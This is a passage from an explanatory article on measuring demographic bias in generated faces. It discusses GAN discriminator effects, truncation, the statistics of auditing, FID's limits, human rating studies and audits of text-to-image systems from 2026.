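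The results for race and skin colour are mixed. Lee and colleagues estimate that StyleGAN2 makes too few Black faces, a shortfall that would correspond to a penalty of about 0.49 in the calculation above. But Thong and colleagues found almost the same share of dark skin in StyleGAN3's output as in the photographs.

### An imbalance from balanced data

In *RepFair-GAN*, Kenfack, Sabbagh and colleagues (2022) found a bias in generated images that the proportions in the training data couldn't explain. They applied a dark filter to half of about 73,000 small photographs of house numbers, then trained a GAN on the full set. About 60% of the images it generated were dark.

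During training, Kenfack and colleagues recorded the discriminator's gradient norm for each group, which is the overall size of the slope of its loss with respect to its parameters, calculated on that group's images. The two norms were close at first, but the darkened group's norm became larger. They hypothesise that a discriminator may become better at separating real from generated images in one group. It would then give the generator less useful slopes for that group than for the other, so the generator would concentrate on the other group.

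To test a remedy for the imbalance, the researchers trained the discriminator on one group at a time and capped the gradient norm. They also tried this on handwritten digits with black or white backgrounds, where the difference between the two groups' shares of the output fell from about 18 percentage points to 3. The imbalance began to return when they set the cap at 20 or higher, even though training still alternated between groups, which suggests that the improvement came from the cap rather than the alternation. But a cap also slows the discriminator's learning in general, so the experiment doesn't establish that unequal norms caused the imbalance.

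The images and networks were far simpler than StyleGAN3-r's. Kenfack and colleagues averaged their results over several training runs, but the paper gives both seven and ten as the number. They counted the dark images with a classifier that was 98% accurate on real photographs. If it was equally accurate on generated images, its errors could shift the share by at most 2 points, too little to explain the 60%.

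They also didn't compare the groups' scores, so the discriminator may not have preferred dark images in Grissom and colleagues' sense. The excess was in dark images, whereas StyleGAN3-r's discriminator gave dark photographs its lowest scores. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that balanced training data doesn't guarantee balanced output and that the discriminator's training may be part of the reason.

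### Truncation

Truncation changes the mix of faces after training is over. StyleGAN's generator first converts the latent vector z into a second vector, w, and then draws the face from w. Truncation moves w towards its average, w̄:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w)$$

A ψ of 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and a ψ of 0 always gives the same average face. People use truncation because it makes the faces look better. In a test by Maluleke and colleagues, raters preferred images at ψ = 0.5 to untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons.

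Maluleke and colleagues studied how this affects the racial makeup of generated faces, using StyleGAN2-ADA, the version of StyleGAN2 for small datasets. They used one generator trained on FFHQ and trained three others on sets of 12,000 FairFace photographs at 128 by 128 pixels. The sets were 80%, 50% and 20% Black, and otherwise white. Mechanical Turk workers labelled 1,000 images from each generator. Without truncation, the proportions of Black and white faces were statistically close to those in the training data.

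With the FFHQ generator, the share of Black faces fell from 4% without truncation to 0% at ψ = 0.5, while the share of white faces rose. Maluleke and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label 10,000 images at each of 11 truncation settings. Stronger truncation increased the majority group's share. For example, when the training set was 80% Black, truncation made the output even more heavily Black.

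The FFHQ model's generator makes Black faces at ψ = 1, so an auditor who finds none in a set of truncated faces can't conclude that the generator is unable to make them or that the discriminator is to blame. Anyone comparing an audit with a discriminator probe should therefore use untruncated images.

### Counting a rare group

Even with the right images, small samples can hide a large relative change in a rare group. Suppose Black faces make up exactly 4% of the training photographs and 3% of the output, so that a quarter of them are missing. The number of generated images needed for an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level is about

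$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

where p₀ is the share in the training data and p₁ the share in the output. With 0.04 and 0.03, the answer is roughly 2,800 images. With 1,000 images, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 35%. Maluleke and colleagues' finding that the generator preserved the proportions in FFHQ therefore rules out very large changes but leaves room for a loss of this size.

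If the auditor also has to estimate the share in the training data from a sample, they need about 5,300 images from each source. Smaller groups require larger samples. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.75%, also a loss of one quarter, takes about 11,500 generated images even if the training share is known exactly.

Auditors usually label samples of this size with software, and its errors matter most for rare groups. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of a group's members that it identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of everyone else that it wrongly puts in the group. The share it reports is

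$$\text{reported share}=p\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)\times\text{false-positive rate}$$

where p is the true share. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%, a true share of 4% reads as 6.5%, and a true share of 3% reads as 5.6%. The auditor would overestimate both shares and underestimate the relative difference between them. Telling the two readings apart takes about 6,000 images, more than twice as many as with perfect labels.

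An auditor who knows the error rates can reverse the formula:

$$p=\frac{\text{reported share}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

The result depends heavily on the classifier's false-positive rate. If the true share is 3% and the false-positive rate on generated faces is 4%, a correction that assumes a 3% false-positive rate gives a share of 4.1%, so the missing faces would seem to be present.

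Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, measured how much such errors matter in practice. They used StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, two GANs trained on celebrity photographs, and had people label about 9,000 faces from each by gender and by whether the hair was black. They then compared the share of faces with each label to the shares reported by several automatic classifiers.

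A classifier with about 97% accuracy misestimated the gender share among StyleGAN2's faces by 4.98% of its true value. Across the GANs, attributes and classifiers, the error ranged from 4.98% to 17.13%. Teo and colleagues note that some published improvements in fairness were smaller than these errors, including one of 2.35%. Their correction method, CLEAM, uses the classifier's error rate for each category and reduced the 4.98% error to 0.62%.

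CLEAM takes its error rates from real photographs, so it works well only if the classifier makes similar mistakes on generated faces. It did in these tests, but the attributes tested were much more common than Black faces are in FFHQ. A small error in the false-positive rate distorts the estimated share far more when the true share is 4%.

### Faces that the generator never makes

An auditor can count how many generated faces have pink hair or look over 70. If there are none, the auditor has nothing to inspect, and may not notice the absence unless they think to look for that kind of face. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) make the more general point in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* that samples show only what a GAN can produce.

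"Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" studied bedrooms and churches, where software can label each pixel as one of 336 kinds of object. Comparing 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones showed which objects took up too little of the generated scenes. An older GAN trained on churches made too few people, cars and fences. StyleGAN matched the bedroom photographs much better than two earlier GANs, but still made too few doors, wardrobes and people.

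Bau and colleagues then took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest image that the later layers of the generator could produce. The objects were usually absent from these images, although the researchers had expected to see badly drawn people and fences. The rest of the scene looked normal, so someone who saw only the generated images would not notice that anything was missing.

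A generator could leave out a hairstyle or an item of religious clothing and still make convincing portraits. Probing the discriminator avoids this problem because a researcher can score any photograph, including kinds the generator never makes. An ideal discriminator would give those photographs high scores, so a high score for a rare hairstyle can point an auditor to something missing from the generator's output.

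The lead could then be checked with Bau and colleagues' method. If the generator's closest reconstruction of a woman in a headscarf consistently replaced the scarf with hair, the generator probably can't draw the scarf. If the reconstruction kept the scarf, the generator might be able to draw it but rarely do so.

### Quality scores and human judgement

Fréchet inception distance (FID) doesn't solve these problems because it combines all groups in one number:

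$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images, Σ_r and Σ_g describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

Suppose a generator leaves out one group and draws everyone else perfectly. If the group makes up 4% of the photographs, the average moves by 4% of the distance between the group's average and everyone else's. Squaring this gives 0.0016 times the squared distance. For a group that makes up half the photographs, the figure is 0.25, about 156 times as large. The second term of the formula also changes, but a generator can leave out a small group and still have a low FID.

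The three FairFace generators in Maluleke and colleagues' study also had similar FIDs, at 5.60 for the one trained on mostly white faces, 5.63 for the balanced one and 5.68 for the one trained on mostly Black faces. But human raters preferred images from the generator trained on mostly white faces to images from the one trained on mostly Black faces in 53.9% of 9,000 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 1 point.

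Maluleke and colleagues also asked the raters to compare real photographs. The raters preferred white faces to Black faces 55.2% of the time (±2.3 points). No generator was involved, so this preference must have come from the raters or the photographs. The raters' preference for the mostly white generator may have had the same source.

Guo, Zhu and Huang (2022), in *Are GANs Biased?*, asked paid online workers to judge whether 200 FFHQ photographs and 200 StyleGAN2 faces were real or fake, with five judgements per image. At first, darker-skinned generated faces passed as real 28.7% of the time and lighter-skinned ones 39.1%, a statistically significant difference.

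The difference disappeared when the workers also had to answer a question about eye color, which was meant to make them look more carefully: 40.9% of darker faces and 40.2% of lighter ones passed. When Guo and colleagues tripled the pay, lighter faces passed more often both with and without the extra question, but neither difference was significant. A small follow-up that asked about gender instead of eye color found a significant difference again. The generated faces were the same each time, so much of the variation must have come from how the workers did the task.

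*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reports another way that race affects such judgements. In the study, 124 white Americans saw white faces, half of them FFHQ photographs and half StyleGAN2 images without obvious faults. They judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human but only 51.1% of the real ones.

Miller and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid that included non-white faces. Participants judged 69.5% of the generated white faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of the photographs of white people. For non-white faces, the figures were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. Miller and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2's white faces are unusually close to an average face because most of its training photographs show white people, and that people find average faces familiar.

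These results make human ratings a poor substitute for discriminator scores. People thought the white generated faces were more human than the photographs, but Miller and colleagues could separate the two with machine learning, using features such as facial proportions. A discriminator might rank these images differently from people, so a low human rating for one group doesn't show that the discriminator scored it low.

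### What the audits of 2026 found

Output audits are important because they measure which people appear when someone uses an image generator. They also work on commercial systems whose internal networks are closed, so that outsiders can't probe their internal preferences. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes an audit of 51,300 images from 27 text-to-image systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8.

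Balestri tested two commercial systems with four prompts that don't mention gender or race. Each system made 400 images per prompt, and software estimated the perceived gender and race of the people in them. More than 96% of all 3,200 images showed someone classified as white. The share classified as men varied greatly:

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
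| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Differences this large can't plausibly come from sampling error or ordinary classifier mistakes. Changing "a human being" to "someone" reversed the majority for GPT Image 1.5, so an audit that used only one of these prompts would have been misleading.

*EmergencyBias* (2026) compared emergency scenes with ordinary ones across seven models and found that demographic imbalances were larger in the emergency scenes, most of all for gender. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* used places, occupations and surnames in its prompts and compared the results with population data. It found that Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented people classified as white more than the other two models did, and produced lighter, less varied skin tones.

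Looking at combinations of attributes can reveal more than looking at each one separately. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with eight openly available models. With a neutral prompt, young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, compared with 5.3% expected from world population figures. Four of the models produced none in 1,000 images.

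In those four models, Black faces of any kind made up less than 1% of the output, so a simple count by race would have revealed the problem. Stable Diffusion 3.5's faces, by contrast, were 97.4% young, 17.2% female and 13.9% Black. If these attributes had been independent, about 23 of its 1,000 faces would have shown young Black women, but Wei and colleagues counted only 6. An auditor who checked each attribute separately would have missed this shortfall. The automatic labels were 90% accurate for race in a test on real photographs, so counts this small are uncertain.

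A system's refusals can also change what an audit measures. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and for 44.0% of the prompts about race, while GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of requests. The two systems' average bias scores therefore cover different sets of prompts. If the refused prompts would have produced the most stereotyped images, Nano Banana 2's average would understate its bias.

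None of these audits can show whether a bias comes from the training photographs, their captions, the image model, a program that rewrites prompts, or a filter. A company could alter the mix of faces by rewriting prompts without changing the image model, and an output audit would show an improvement. Users would benefit, but the improvement might disappear if another company used the same model without the rewriting.

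### When a preference does no harm

A discriminator's preference isn't always harmful. If it scores one group lower but the generator still draws that group accurately and often enough, someone who uses only the generated faces isn't harmed by the lower scores. The scores may still interest researchers who study how networks learn, but they don't show that the generated faces are biased.

Selecting images by their discriminator scores can reduce a group's share of them. Suppose a group makes up 4% of a generator's output and its average score is half a standard deviation below everyone else's. If a company keeps only the highest-scoring tenth of the images, the group's share falls to about 1.5%, assuming that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The same would happen to photographs if someone used the scores to clean a dataset. Azadi and colleagues' discriminator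 rejection sampling also selects images by score, but it aims to correct the output's proportions and would do so if the scores were accurate.

A score gap and an output imbalance therefore need separate measurements. To test whether the gap leads to the imbalance, a researcher could save checkpoints throughout training, then compare the groups' scores on held-out photographs and count the groups in untruncated output at each checkpoint. If, in several training runs, a group scored low before its share of the output began to fall, that would directly support the claim by Grissom and colleagues. A stronger test would be to add a small penalty for dark images to the generator's loss alone and measure how much darker or lighter the output became as the penalty increased.
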